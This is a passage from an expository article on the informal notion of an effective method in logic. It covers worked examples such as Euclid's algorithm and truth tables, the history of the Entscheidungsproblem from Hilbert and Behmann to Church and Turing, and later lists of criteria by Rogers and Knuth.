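# Effective methods: the informal idea of computability and its criteria

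## What an effective method is

An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow by rote, using pencil and paper, and that always leads to the right answer after finitely many steps. Long multiplication and the schoolroom test for whether a number is prime are examples. Logicians relied on this informal idea well before anyone defined it exactly. Producing a method is enough to show that a problem has one, but logicians needed an exact definition to prove that a problem has none, because such a proof must cover every possible method. In 1936 Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and Emil Post each published an exact definition meant to replace the informal idea.

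The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) breaks the informal idea into four conditions. In slightly different words:

1. The method consists of finitely many exact instructions, each of them expressible in finitely many symbols.
2. Anyone who follows the instructions without a slip reaches the desired result after finitely many steps.
3. A human being can do the work, at least in principle, with no equipment except pencil and paper.
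4. Following the instructions takes no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

"Effective" and "mechanical" are technical terms here. A method that gives the right answer nine times in ten is not effective in the logician's sense, although a drug that helps nine patients in ten is effective in the everyday sense. An effective method also need not be practicable. Smith (2020), in *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems*, counts a method as effective even if running it would take longer than the universe has left. "Mechanical" describes how a person works when following rules without having to think about them, and no machine need be involved. Enderton (2011), in *Computability Theory*, pictures a "diligent clerk" who is very good at following directions and not too clever.

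### Euclid's algorithm

Euclid's *Elements*, from about 300 BC, contains a method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both without remainder. In modern wording:

1. Write down the two numbers, the larger one first.
2. Divide the first number by the second and note the remainder.
3. If the remainder is 0, stop. The second number is the answer.
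4. Otherwise put the second number in the first one's place, put the remainder in the second one's place, and go back to step 2.

With 1071 and 462 the work looks like this:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The answer is 21.

The instructions are exact, in that nothing in the four lines depends on the clerk's judgement. Only the word "divide" might seem inexact, and the clerk can replace division with repeated subtraction, as Euclid did. For example, 1071 − 462 = 609 and 609 − 462 = 147, which is less than 462, so 147 is the remainder. Subtraction can in turn be reduced to rules for single digits and for borrowing.

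The method has to stop because the remainders shrink. Each remainder is smaller than the number the clerk has just divided by, and it becomes the next divisor. So the sequence 462, 147, 21, 0 can only go down, and because its terms are whole numbers and never negative, it must reach 0 within 462 steps. Gabriel Lamé proved a much tighter bound in 1844. He showed that the number of divisions is never more than five times the number of digits in the smaller number, which is 15 here, though three were enough. The definition requires only a finite number of steps, so the cruder bound is sufficient.

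The result is also correct. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides 147, because 147 = 1071 − 2 × 462. Conversely, any number that divides both 462 and 147 divides 1071. So the pairs (1071, 462) and (462, 147) have the same common divisors, and by the same reasoning, so does the pair (147, 21). Since 21 divides 147, the greatest common divisor is 21.

The clerk does not need to know that argument, or even what a common divisor is, to follow the four lines and get 21. The ban on ingenuity applies only to the person following the instructions. Inventing a method, or proving that it works, may take any amount of ingenuity.

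### The truth-table test

Euclid's algorithm produces a number, but many methods logicians care about produce a "yes" or a "no". A decision procedure is an effective method that gives the correct yes-or-no answer to every question in a given class.

The standard example comes from propositional logic, whose formulas consist of letters standing for statements, joined by connectives such as "not", "and" and "if … then". A formula is a tautology if it is true for every combination of truth values of its letters. To test a formula, the clerk writes one row for each combination, works out the formula's value in each row from the innermost brackets outwards, and checks the last column. If every entry is T, the answer is yes; otherwise it is no.

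Few people can tell at a glance whether the formula ((P → Q) → P) → P, where the arrow means "if … then", is a tautology. The clerk needs one rule: an arrow formula is false when its left side is true and its right side is false, and true otherwise.

| P | Q | P → Q | (P → Q) → P | ((P → Q) → P) → P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | T |
| T | F | F | T | T |
| F | T | T | F | T |
| F | F | T | F | T |

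The last column contains only T, so the formula is a tautology. The column before it gives the values of the shorter formula (P → Q) → P, which is not a tautology because two of those values are F. A formula with *n* letters needs 2ⁿ rows, and each row takes one small step per connective, so the method always finishes.

The advice "look for a clever proof" is not an effective method. A proof here is a derivation in a formal system, a set of axioms and rules of inference stated so exactly that a clerk can check by rote whether something is a proof. The most important such system is first-order logic, which adds "for every *x*" and "there is an *x*" to the connectives of propositional logic. Someone who wonders whether a first-order sentence is valid (true under every interpretation) might, as the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* put it, try to construct a proof. Finding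 one settles the question. But the advice does not tell them which line to write next, and if they find nothing after a week, they cannot tell whether the sentence has no proof or they were not clever enough to find one. Enderton imagines a mathematician so brilliant that he or she can look at any sentence of arithmetic and say whether it is true. Even that would not be an effective method, because the mathematician has no instructions to give the clerk.

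The clerk can search for a proof without any cleverness. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so the clerk can write out all strings in order of length and check whether each one proves the sentence. If the sentence has a proof, the clerk will eventually find it. If it has none, the clerk will go on writing forever and never be able to answer "no", so the search is mechanical but is not a decision procedure.

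The Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem") is the question of whether first-order logic has a decision procedure. David Hilbert's circle in Göttingen posed it in the 1920s. Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called it the main problem of mathematical logic in 1928, and Hilbert expected a solution. Church and Turing showed independently in 1936 that no such decision procedure exists.

### From questions to functions

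Logicians usually state such results in terms of functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a function *T* whose inputs are the formulas of propositional logic, where *T*(*x*) is 1 if *x* is a tautology and 0 if it is not. Anyone who has the truth-table test can calculate *T* by adding a final instruction to write 1 for yes and 0 for no. Conversely, a method for calculating *T* becomes a decision procedure once the clerk reads 1 as yes and 0 as no. The choice of numbers does not matter. Smith follows Gödel in using 0 for yes. Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, used 2 and remarked in a footnote that the choice was accidental.

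A function is effectively calculable if there is an effective method of finding its value for every argument. *T* is effectively calculable, and so is the greatest common divisor, a function of two arguments whose value for 1071 and 462 is 21. The definition therefore covers both decision problems and ordinary calculations.

One can also encode formulas as numbers, which is why so much of the theory deals only with functions of whole numbers. Church, adapting a technique of Gödel's, gives each symbol a number. If the symbols of a formula have the numbers *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃ and so on, the formula gets the number 2^*t*₁ × 3^*t*₂ × 5^*t*₃ and so on through the primes. The clerk can calculate this number from the formula by rote, and can also recover the formula by rote by factoring the number.

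Church's first illustration shows why the word "effectively" matters. The problem is to determine, for any positive whole number *n*, whether there are positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* with *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ*. Restated, it asks for an effectively calculable function *f* such that *f*(*n*) = 2 exactly when such numbers exist. Church observes that the problem becomes trivial without the condition of effective calculability. For each *n*, such numbers either exist or do not, so a function with the right values exists anyway. Solving the problem requires a way to calculate that function.

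Every function so far has been total, meaning that it has a value for each argument of the relevant kind. A partial function may lack a value for some arguments. Enderton's example is subtraction within the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), where 5 − 2 is 3 but 2 − 5 has no value.

### Variations on the definition

The phrase "desired result" combines several requirements, which some writers list separately. Suber, in *Glossary of First-Order Logic*, requires that the method give some answer, that the answer be correct, that it come after finitely many steps, and that all this hold for every problem in the class. Smith defines an algorithm as step-by-step instructions that leave no room for judgement or coin tosses, and an effective computation as an algorithm that also terminates. Suber, by contrast, treats "algorithm" as another name for an effective method, so the word's meaning varies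 slightly between textbooks.

These differences mostly don't affect which methods count as effective, but Suber also reports an optional requirement that does. Under this requirement, a method given an input from outside the class of problems it is for may stop without an answer or run forever, but it must not return a value as if that were the answer. Enderton includes this requirement in the definition of an effectively calculable partial function. A procedure for subtracting natural numbers that returned 3 for 2 − 5 would not meet Enderton's definition, even if it were correct whenever the answer is a natural number.

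The lenient and strict definitions differ in a slightly artificial case. Let the class consist of exactly those first-order formulas that have no proof, and let the question about each be whether it has one. The correct answer is always "no", so on the lenient definition the single instruction "write 'no'" is an effective method. On the strict definition, the method must produce "no" for every unprovable formula and never for a provable one. A clerk who had such a method could alternate its steps with those of a search through all possible proofs. For any formula, one of the two would eventually yield a result, so the clerk would have a decision procedure for first-order logic. No such procedure exists, so on the strict definition this class has no effective method.

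### The exact counterparts

The 1936 papers put several exact notions beside the informal one.

A function is *recursive* (in full, "general recursive") if finitely many equations define it and one can derive from them exactly one value for each argument by substituting numerals for variables and replacing equals with equals. For example, the equations *f*(*x*, 1) = *S*(*x*) and *f*(*x*, *S*(*y*)) = *S*(*f*(*x*, *y*)) define addition of positive integers, where *S*(*x*) is the number after *x*. Since 2 is *S*(1), the value of *f*(2, 2) is *S*(*f*(2, 1)), which is *S*(*S*(2)), or 4.

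*Lambda-definability* is defined in Church's lambda calculus, a notation in which each positive integer is a formula. The formula for 2 expresses applying something twice, and the formula for 3 expresses applying it three times. A function is lambda-definable if there is a formula that, applied to the formula for any argument, turns into the formula for the function's value for that argument through repeated substitution.

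A *Turing machine* is Turing's exact model of a human computer, which in 1936 meant a person who calculates by fixed rules. The machine has finitely many internal states and a tape of squares, which it reads and writes one at a time. The *Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Computability Theory* describes the machine's program as a table. Each line specifies, for a given state and symbol on the current square, which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to go into next. If the table has no line for the current state and symbol, the machine halts.

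These notions look very different, but Church, Stephen Kleene and Turing proved that they pick out the same functions of positive integers. The *Church-Turing thesis* is the claim that every function a person can calculate by an effective method is recursive and can be computed by a Turing machine. The converse is easy, because a machine's table is a finite list of exact instructions that a person can follow with pencil and paper, without any ingenuity. The thesis itself equates an informal idea with a mathematical definition. The negative answer to the Entscheidungsproblem depends on the thesis, because Church and Turing proved mathematically only that no recursive function and no Turing machine decides first-order logic. The thesis is needed to conclude that no effective method does.

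## How the criteria came to be stated

The four conditions are a later summary. Before 1936, each writer stated the part that mattered for the problem at hand. Hilbert asked for finitely many operations, Behmann for calculation without thinking, and Hardy for a finite system of rules.

### Leibniz and Peirce

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who demonstrated a calculating machine in London and Paris in 1673, hoped for a method that would settle arguments as mechanically as multiplication gives a product. He planned to represent truths by numbers, so that people who disagreed could simply say "Let us calculate", as he wrote in 1685. He wanted the method to cover metaphysics, physics and ethics as well as mathematics, but never made much progress with it.

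In notes for lectures in Boston in 1903, Charles Sanders Peirce described a procedure for determining whether any given formula of propositional logic is satisfiable, meaning that at least one combination of truth values makes it true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called the routine so comprehensive that it would be easy to define a machine to perform it, but added that its complexity made it impracticable. Both remarks fit the modern idea of an effective method. Peirce also looked for a similar procedure for a diagrammatic version of first-order logic but did not find one.

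### Hilbert's "finite number of operations"

In 1900 David Hilbert presented a list of 23 unsolved problems to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris. The tenth concerns Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, to be solved in whole numbers. For example, *x*² − 2*y*² = 1 has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 2, but 3*x* + 6*y* = 1 has none, because the left side is always a multiple of 3. Hilbert asked for a single process that would determine, "by a finite number of operations", whether any given equation of this kind has a solution.

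The quoted phrase rules out the obvious approach, which is to try every pair of whole numbers in some fixed order. A clerk doing this would eventually find a solution to the first equation but would go on forever with the second. But Hilbert did not say that the process must consist of exact instructions, or that a person must be able to follow it without ingenuity, probably because he thought both went without saying.

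Hilbert also said in Paris that every definite mathematical problem must have either a solution or a proof that no solution is possible. A proof that the process he wanted does not exist would therefore have settled the tenth problem. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed such a proof, which depends on exact definitions that nobody had in 1900.

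In a lecture in Zurich in 1917, Hilbert listed several hard questions about the nature of mathematical knowledge. He gave first place to the decidability of a mathematical question by a finite number of operations, and called the study of this concept an important new field of research. One of his examples, from his own early work on algebraic invariants, shows that a proof can establish that a finite answer exists without giving a method for finding it. Algebraic invariants are expressions that keep their value when the variables change in prescribed ways. Hilbert had proved that a finite set of invariants generates all the others, but the proof gave no way to list that set and no limit on its size. He needed quite different ideas to show that one can construct the list in a finite number of operations and state a limit on that number before starting.

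### Behmann's lecture

Heinrich Behmann, a former doctoral student of Hilbert's, came closest to the modern list. On May 10, 1921, he lectured to the Göttingen Mathematical Society on what he called the general decision problem. Mancosu and Zach published the German text with a partial translation in *Heinrich Behmann's 1921 Lecture on the Decision Problem* (2015). They think the lecture's title may be the first public use of the word "Entscheidungsproblem".

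Behmann started from the observation that mathematicians usually attack single problems first, with whatever means they have, and later find general methods for wide classes of problems. Once there is a method for solving cubic equations, for example, solving one is "a mere exercise in computation", because we know that we can find the solution and how to find it. When we try to prove a theorem, we know neither, and each new theorem may need a lucky idea that effort cannot force. Mathematicians could already give numerical calculations to assistants, but they were still far from being able to give proofs to "mathematical laborers", who are much like Enderton's diligent clerk.

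Formal logic had not closed this gap, because its axioms and rules let anyone check a proof line by line but gave no method for finding one. Behmann agreed that proving had become something like a game. He compared it to chess, where the rules determine which moves are allowed but not which ones a player should make. Similarly, the rules of inference allow many next lines at each point in a proof, and choosing a good one still takes inventiveness. Behmann wanted rules for the whole course of the calculation, which would mean "an elimination of thinking in favor of mechanical calculation".

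The procedure he asked for had to meet these requirements:

- It gives complete instructions for determining whether any given logical or mathematical statement is correct or false.
- The calculation is deterministic. The German word is *zwangsläufig*, which suggests a course that one is forced to follow.
- The calculation reaches its verdict after finitely many steps.
- The only permitted means is mechanical calculation according to the instructions, without any thinking "in the narrower sense".

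Behmann added in parentheses that a machine might one day do the work.

These requirements are not redundant. The clerk's search through all strings of symbols for a proof has rules for every step, which answers the complaint about chess. But if the statement has no proof, the search never ends, so it fails the requirement of finitely many steps.

Behmann's version omits the modern list's requirement that the instructions be finite in number and its mention of pencil and paper. But he stated determinism outright, while the modern list requires only "exact" instructions. Mancosu and Zach admire the lecture's reflections on computation but do not think they amount to a coherent analysis of a deterministic procedure. That seems right, because Behmann explained mechanical calculation as calculation without thinking and gave no independent account of which steps a person can take without thinking.

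### Why the Entscheidungsproblem mattered

Behmann compared a general decision procedure to the philosopher's stone and said it would turn all of mathematics into "one enormous triviality". Following Giuseppe Peano and Bertrand Russell, he believed that one can express every mathematical statement in purely logical terms, so a procedure that decided every logical statement would also decide every mathematical one.

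If a theory has finitely many first-order axioms *A*₁, …, *Aₙ*, a statement *S* follows from them exactly when the single formula (*A*₁ and … and *Aₙ*) → *S* is valid. A clerk with a decision procedure for validity could therefore find out whether *S* is a theorem by testing this formula. The same procedure would work for every other theory of this kind. Moses Schönfinkel, another member of Hilbert's group, described the Entscheidungsproblem in a draft as the problem of "solving all problems".

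According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem*, Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann pointed out in their 1928 textbook that a decision procedure would also resolve questions of consistency. A theory is inconsistent if its axioms imply both some statement and its negation. Russell had found such a contradiction in set theory, and Hilbert badly wanted a proof that arithmetic had none. For a theory with finitely many axioms, the clerk would test whether the axioms imply "*P* and not *P*". If they don't, the theory is consistent.

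Hilbert and Ackermann wanted a procedure that decides, by finitely many operations, whether a given formula is valid, or whether it is satisfiable. These two versions of the problem are equivalent because a formula is valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable. Church and Turing asked instead whether a formula is provable. This is the same problem, since Kurt Gödel had shown in his 1929 dissertation that every valid first-order formula is provable.

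### Newman and Hermann on whether a process ends

Max Newman, a Cambridge topologist, concentrated on termination in a 1923 paper on the foundations of mathematics. He treated logic and mathematics as made up of "processes", set out axioms for them, and developed a general method for investigating whether a given process terminates. He took a process to be possible if it halts, and he considered whether it halts the most important thing to find out about it. He also described a "symbolic machine" for producing numbers. The paper does not mention the Entscheidungsproblem, but Newman's lectures in 1935 introduced Turing to the problem.

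Grete Hermann, a student of Emmy Noether in Göttingen, used the phrase "finitely many steps" in the title of her 1926 paper. She took it to mean that one can state an upper limit on the number of operations, so a procedure that must end eventually but has no known limit did not satisfy her. *Hermann algorithms* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics confirms that she claimed such a limit for each kind of computation in the paper. According to the biographical article *Grete Hermann* (2008), she finished this work before anyone had formalized the idea of an effective procedure.

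A typical problem in this area is ideal membership. Given polynomials *f*₀, *f*₁, …, *fₙ*, one asks whether there are polynomials *g*₁, …, *gₙ* such that *f*₀ = *g*₁*f*₁ + … + *gₙfₙ*. For example, let *f*₁ be *xy* − 1 and let *f*₂ be *y*² − 1. The polynomial *x* − *y* passes the test, because

*x* − *y* = *y*(*xy* − 1) − *x*(*y*² − 1).

How would a clerk find the multipliers *y* and −*x*, or discover that no multipliers exist? If the clerk knew how high the degrees of the multipliers might have to go, there would be a routine way to do it:

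1. Write each multiplier as a polynomial of the highest degree allowed, with unknown coefficients.
2. Multiply everything out and compare the coefficients on the two sides. This gives finitely many linear equations for the unknowns.
3. Solve the equations by elimination, or find that they have no solution.

Without a limit on the degrees, the clerk could only try degree 1, then degree 2, and so on. That search finds multipliers if there are any, but it never justifies the answer "no". Hermann showed how to calculate a limit from the degrees of the given polynomials and the number of variables. As *Ideal Membership in Polynomial Rings over the Integers* notes, the resulting system of linear equations is enormous but finite, so the problem has a decision procedure.

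Hermann's limit holds when the coefficients can be fractions. If they must be whole numbers, no limit that depends only on the degrees and the number of variables can work for the multipliers, a difference that *On quantitative aspects of ideal membership certificate and GCD inequality for polynomials* (2026) also stresses. A small example shows why. Let *f*₀ = 1, *f*₁ = 8 and *f*₂ = 1 − 2*x*. Then

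1 = *x*³ · 8 + (1 + 2*x* + 4*x*²)(1 − 2*x*).

The multiplier of 8 must have degree at least 3. When *x* = ½, 1 − 2*x* is zero, so the multiplier must equal ⅛. A polynomial with whole-number coefficients and degree 2 or less can only equal a multiple of ¼ at that point. Replacing 8 with 2¹⁰⁰ raises the required degree to 100, although the degrees of the given polynomials stay the same. Mathematicians have had a decision procedure for the whole-number case since at least the early 1970s, but its limits must depend on the size of the coefficients.

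### Decision procedures for parts of first-order logic

Meanwhile logicians were making progress on the Entscheidungsproblem, one class of formulas at a time. In 1915 Leopold Löwenheim showed how to decide formulas that contain only one-place predicates, such as "*x* is red", and no relations, such as "*x* is larger than *y*". Behmann found this independently. Hilbert and Paul Bernays outlined a much simpler argument in a lecture course in the winter of 1922–23.

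Suppose a formula contains *k* one-place predicates and no identity sign. Each individual either satisfies a given predicate or doesn't, so there are at most 2ᵏ kinds of individual. The formula cannot distinguish between individuals of the same kind, so if an interpretation makes it false, it stays false when all but one individual of each kind are removed. The clerk therefore needs to check only interpretations with at most 2ᵏ individuals, and there are finitely many of those.

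Take the formula "if something is *F*, then everything is *F*". There are two kinds of individual, so the clerk has three cases to check:

- Everything is *F*. The formula is true.
- Nothing is *F*. The formula is true.
- There is one individual that is *F* and one that is not. The formula is false.

The formula is therefore not valid.

Behmann's own result also covered formulas about all properties or about some property. His method removes the references to properties one by one until only a condition on the number of objects remains. For example, "there is a property that something has and something lacks" is true exactly when there are at least two objects. It is false when there is only one, so it is not valid.

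In 1928 Bernays and Schönfinkel dealt with formulas in which every "there is" comes before every "for every". If some interpretation makes such a formula true, we can pick one individual for each "there is" and discard the rest. Whatever held of every individual still holds of those that remain, so the formula is still true. A formula that begins with three occurrences of "there is" therefore needs at most three individuals, and the clerk can again test whether it is satisfiable by checking all the cases.

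Frank Ramsey, Jacques Herbrand, Gödel and others found procedures for further classes. Hilbert and Ackermann had some reason to write in 1928 that they expected a "systematic, so to speak computational treatment" of logical formulas. But checking small interpretations cannot work for first-order logic as a whole. Consider these three statements about a relation "less than":

- For every *x* there is a *y* such that *x* is less than *y*.
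- Nothing is less than itself.
- If *x* is less than *y* and *y* is less than *z*, then *x* is less than *z*.

All three statements are true of the whole numbers, but no interpretation with finitely many individuals makes them all true. Every individual must have a larger one, and the second and third statements prevent the resulting sequence from returning to an individual already in it. A clerk who checked only finite interpretations would wrongly conclude that the three statements contradict each other.

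### Why a negative answer needed a definition

None of this work required a definition of "effective method". Löwenheim and Behmann wanted to show that a procedure exists, and they could do this by producing one. Anyone who doubted them could follow the steps and see that none required ingenuity. Readers with slightly different ideas of what "mechanical" means would still agree that these procedures were mechanical. Mancosu and Zach point out that logicians at the time had not precisely defined validity or satisfiability either.

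A proof that no procedure exists has to start from some fact that holds for every possible effective method, including those nobody has thought of. Showing that all the known procedures fail is not enough, because someone may invent another.

A geometer can show that any angle can be bisected with ruler and compass by drawing the construction. To prove in 1837 that no construction trisects every angle, Pierre Wantzel needed an exact description of what ruler and compass can do, namely that each step yields only lengths obtainable from earlier ones by addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. In the 1920s logicians had no comparable description of the steps in a mechanical procedure.

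John von Neumann worked with the Göttingen group in the mid-1920s. In a paper he finished by the middle of 1925 and published in 1927, he wrote that there seemed to be no way to find a general criterion for whether a formula is provable. He admitted that he could not prove this, and that there was "no clue whatsoever" how such a proof would go. In 1931 he called the problem "far too difficult".

The early pessimists doubted that a decision procedure could exist mainly because of what it would do to mathematics. Von Neumann thought that mathematics in its current sense would cease to exist if a perfectly mechanical rule let anyone decide whether a given proposition has a proof. Hermann Weyl wrote in 1927 that nobody would ever discover such a rule, which he called the philosopher's stone. G. H. Hardy told an audience in Cambridge in 1928 that one should not expect "a finite system of rules"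 for determining whether any given formula is provable. He thought this very fortunate, because such rules would end mathematicians' activities.

This argument is weak. Even a consequence as bad as Hardy feared would not make the procedure impossible, and the consequence does not follow anyway. The truth-table test decides every formula of propositional logic, but a formula with 100 letters needs 2¹⁰⁰ rows, more than 10³⁰. A decision procedure for all of mathematics could have been as useless in practice, in which case mathematicians would have carried on looking for proofs. Peirce had already seen that a routine can be fully mechanical and still impracticable.

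Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 gave better grounds for doubting that the Entscheidungsproblem could be solved. It showed that a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic, such as that of *Principia Mathematica*, has statements it can neither prove nor refute. Mathematicians could no longer hope to equate truth with provability in a single system. But as Newman later explained, there might still have been a mechanical way to sort statements into those the system proves, those it refutes and those it leaves open. Herbrand wrote in 1931 that a solution seemed unlikely but that nobody had proved it impossible.

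In the early 1920s, Emil Post argued that the decision problem is unsolvable for a class of symbol-manipulating systems he called normal systems, but the account of this work did not appear until 1965. Like Church and Turing in 1936, he could make his argument because he had first described the systems exactly.

### The later lists

The informal definition stayed in use after the exact ones appeared. In 1939 J. Barkley Rosser, a student of Church's, explained that an effective method is one in which every step is precisely determined in advance and which is certain to produce the answer in finitely many steps. Church declined to give a rigorous definition of effectiveness in *Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (1956), twenty years after he had proposed one. In a passage that *Not All Computational Methods Are Effective Methods* quotes along with several other definitions, he explained that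 the informal notion is enough to tell effective methods from non-effective ones in the cases the reader will meet. Church also described an effective method as one for which it would be possible to build a computing machine.

Hartley Rogers gave a much longer account in *Theory of Recursive Functions and Effective Computability* (1967). He listed ten features, and thought that virtually all mathematicians would accept five of them:

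- The set of instructions is finite.
- There is an agent who can carry them out.
- The agent can make, store and retrieve the steps of the computation.
- The computation proceeds in separate steps and uses no continuous quantities.
- The computation uses no dice or other random devices.

The other five concern limits, and Rogers expected less agreement on them. He set no fixed limit on the size of the inputs, the size of the set of instructions or the amount of storage, but he did limit the capacity of the agent. He also did not require that anyone be able to estimate in advance how long the computation would take.

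Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming* (1968) names five properties of an algorithm: finiteness, definiteness, input, output and effectiveness. Knuth uses "effectiveness" more narrowly than logicians do, to mean only that the operations are basic enough for a person to do them exactly, in a finite time, with pencil and paper. He also thinks an algorithm should take a *reasonable* number of steps, a practical demand that most logicians leave out. George Boolos, John Burgess and Richard Jeffrey, in the 2007 edition of *Computability and Logic*, focus mostly on the instructions, which must not tell the person to ask someone else or to work out for themselves what to do.

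The table sets these statements beside the earlier ones. A dash means that the statement in question does not mention the condition.

| Statement | Instructions | Number of steps | Who or what does the work | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert 1900 | a process | finite | – | – |
| Peirce 1903 | a comprehensive routine | – | possibly a machine | – |
| Behmann 1921 | complete, deterministic | finite | laborers, perhaps a machine | none "in the narrower sense" |
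| Newman 1923 | processes governed by axioms | the process must halt | a "symbolic machine" | – |
| Hermann 1926 | – | finite, with a stated limit | – | – |
| Von Neumann 1927 | a mechanical rule | – | anyone | "perfectly mechanical" |
| Hilbert and Ackermann 1928 | a determinate procedure | finite | – | "so to speak computational" |
| Hardy 1929 | a finite system of rules | – | – | "mechanical" |
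| Rosser 1939 | every step fixed in advance | finite | – | – |
| Church 1956 | – | – | possibly a machine | – |
| Rogers 1967 | finite set | finite, no advance estimate needed | an agent of limited capacity | clerical, no dice |
| Knuth 1968 | precisely defined | finite and reasonable | a person with pencil and paper | basic operations only |
| Boolos, Burgess and Jeffrey 2007 | definite and explicit | enough to determine the value | – | no ingenuity, no outside information |
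| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | finite number, exact | finite | a person with pencil and paper | no insight, intuition or ingenuity |

From Hilbert onwards, the condition that appears most regularly is a finite number of steps. Hardy's is the only statement before 1936 to require a finite number of rules, probably because other writers assumed that a method can be written down. Pencil and paper are mentioned only after Turing's 1936 paper, in which he analysed what a person does when calculating on paper.

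The writers mostly mention different things, but Hermann and Rogers disagree. Hermann accepted a computation as finite only if she could state a limit on the number of operations. Rogers considered and rejected such a requirement, so a procedure that is sure to end, but at an unknown time, counts as effective for Rogers but not for Hermann.

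## Finite and exact instructions

The first condition on the modern list is that the instructions be finite in number and in length. Without it, every function would be effectively calculable. An infinite book could list every first-order formula and correctly label each one "valid" or "not valid", since every formula is one or the other. To test a formula, a clerk would turn the pages until it came up, which would happen after finitely many lines, and copy the label. This would take no ingenuity. If that book counted as a set of instructions, the Entscheidungsproblem would have a trivial solution, and so would every other decision problem.

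The instructions must be limited in length as well as number, because one infinitely long instruction could contain the whole book. The clerk also must not start with paper that already has all the answers on it. In *Means-Fit Effectivity*, Gurevich (2020) discusses this problem for abstract state machines, a very general mathematical model of step-by-step procedures. His earlier axioms for them allowed procedures that are not effective, partly because the initial state could contain an infinite amount of information. To exclude these procedures, he requires that a calculation start with only the input and some basic operations.

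The multiplication table is infinite too, but schoolchildren need to learn only the products of single digits and a few rules for carrying and adding, which determine every other entry. An effective method always replaces an infinite table with something finite, and most tables have no such replacement. One can arrange all finite lists of instructions in a single sequence, by length and then alphabetically, but Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no sequence contains every function of natural numbers. If each list determines at most one function, some functions have no effective method. This argument does not help with the Entscheidungsproblem, because it gives no way to tell whether a particular function has an effective method.

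### Finite classes of questions

A finite table of answers is an effective method for any finite class of questions. For example, there are finitely many chess positions, so a table could list whether White can force a win from each. Nobody could write it out, but an effective method need not be practicable. A table could also list which first-order formulas of at most 100 symbols are valid, if the symbols come from a fixed finite stock. Church and Turing's result doesn't conflict with this, because it concerns a single method for formulas of every length.

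Finitely many exceptions therefore never affect whether a problem has an effective method. If a method gives the right answer for all but seven formulas, adding seven lines to the instructions corrects it. For the same reason, a few awkward formulas cannot be what makes first-order logic undecidable. Even if a table lists the answers for any finite number of formulas, the rest still have no decision procedure.

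### Permissions and instructions

Exact instructions determine what the clerk does at each step, which step comes next and when to stop. In a 1967 textbook that Gurevich quotes, the logician Joseph Shoenfield describes this using functions. A calculation is a sequence of expressions *a*₀, *a*₁, …, *aₙ* that begins with the argument and ends with the value. A calculable function *G* produces each expression from the earlier ones, and a calculable test *P* determines whether the calculation is complete. Shoenfield admitted that this is circular as a definition of "calculable", but *G* covers only a single step, so it must be very simple.

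Each instruction must be simple enough for the clerk to follow. "Write 1 if the formula is valid and 0 if it is not" determines the result completely, but the clerk still doesn't know how to find out whether the formula is valid.

Rules of inference have a different shortcoming. Each application of a rule is simple enough, but the rules specify "only what one may do, and not what one should do", as Behmann put it in the lecture that Mancosu and Zach published. Here is a tiny proof system with numbers in place of formulas:

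- You may write down 1.
- If you have a number, you may write down its double.
- If you have a number greater than 3, you may write down that number minus 3.

The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 5 is a proof of 5. At 8, the next line could also have been 16, and nothing in the rules favours one over the other. To get a procedure, we have to add an order of work. "Always double the last number" is exact, but it produces 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on and never reaches 5. This order works better:

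1. Write 1.
2. Find the first number on the list that has no tick.
3. Write its double at the end of the list. If the number is greater than 3, also write the number minus 3. Leave out anything already on the list.
4. Tick the number and go back to step 2.

The list begins 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 5, 32, 13, 10, 64, 29, 26, 20, 7. Every number with a proof eventually appears, because each number on the list has only finitely many ahead of it, so the clerk reaches them all. The clerk never has to choose well, because the procedure eventually makes every permitted move. For formal systems in general, the search through all strings of symbols also eventually finds everything that has a proof, even if a rule allows infinitely many next lines.

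The number 3 never appears in the list, because the list starts with a number that is not a multiple of 3, and neither doubling nor subtracting 3 can turn such a number into a multiple of 3. A clerk searching the list for 3 would never finish, so exact instructions alone do not guarantee that a search ends.

### Free choice and dice

Many ordinary methods leave the clerk some freedom. In the truth-table test, for example, the clerk can write the rows in any order without changing the result. Adding a rule that fixes the order would remove this freedom.

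A method could also let the clerk guess. To find out whether a propositional formula is satisfiable, the clerk might guess a truth value for each letter and work out the formula's value. If it comes out true, the formula is satisfiable. If it comes out false, a different guess may still make it true. But the clerk can avoid guessing by going through all 2ⁿ combinations for *n* letters. Rescorla, in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability* (2007), reports the philosopher Wilfried Sieg's more general point that deterministic machines can simulate non-deterministic ones, so a ban on free choice does not change what is computable.

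Rogers's ban on dice rules out some very reliable procedures. The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a large number is prime by repeating a calculation with randomly chosen numbers. If the number is not prime, each trial has at most a ¼ chance of failing to reveal this. After 50 independent trials, the chance of a wrong answer is below 10⁻³⁰, much lower than the chance that a human clerk makes a slip. The test still isn't an effective method, because a clerk who follows its instructions perfectly can get a wrong answer.

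Random devices do not let the clerk calculate any additional functions. Suppose that a method uses tosses of a fair coin, at most one per step, and gives the right value for every argument with a probability greater than ½. A clerk without a coin can follow the method for *k* steps under every possible sequence of *k* tosses, for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write down the first answer that more than half of the sequences of some length lead to. This answer will eventually appear and must be right, because the right answer has a probability greater than ½ and any wrong answer therefore has a probability below ½. Rogers's exclusion of random devices thus affects which methods are effective, but not which functions are effectively calculable.

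### Recipes

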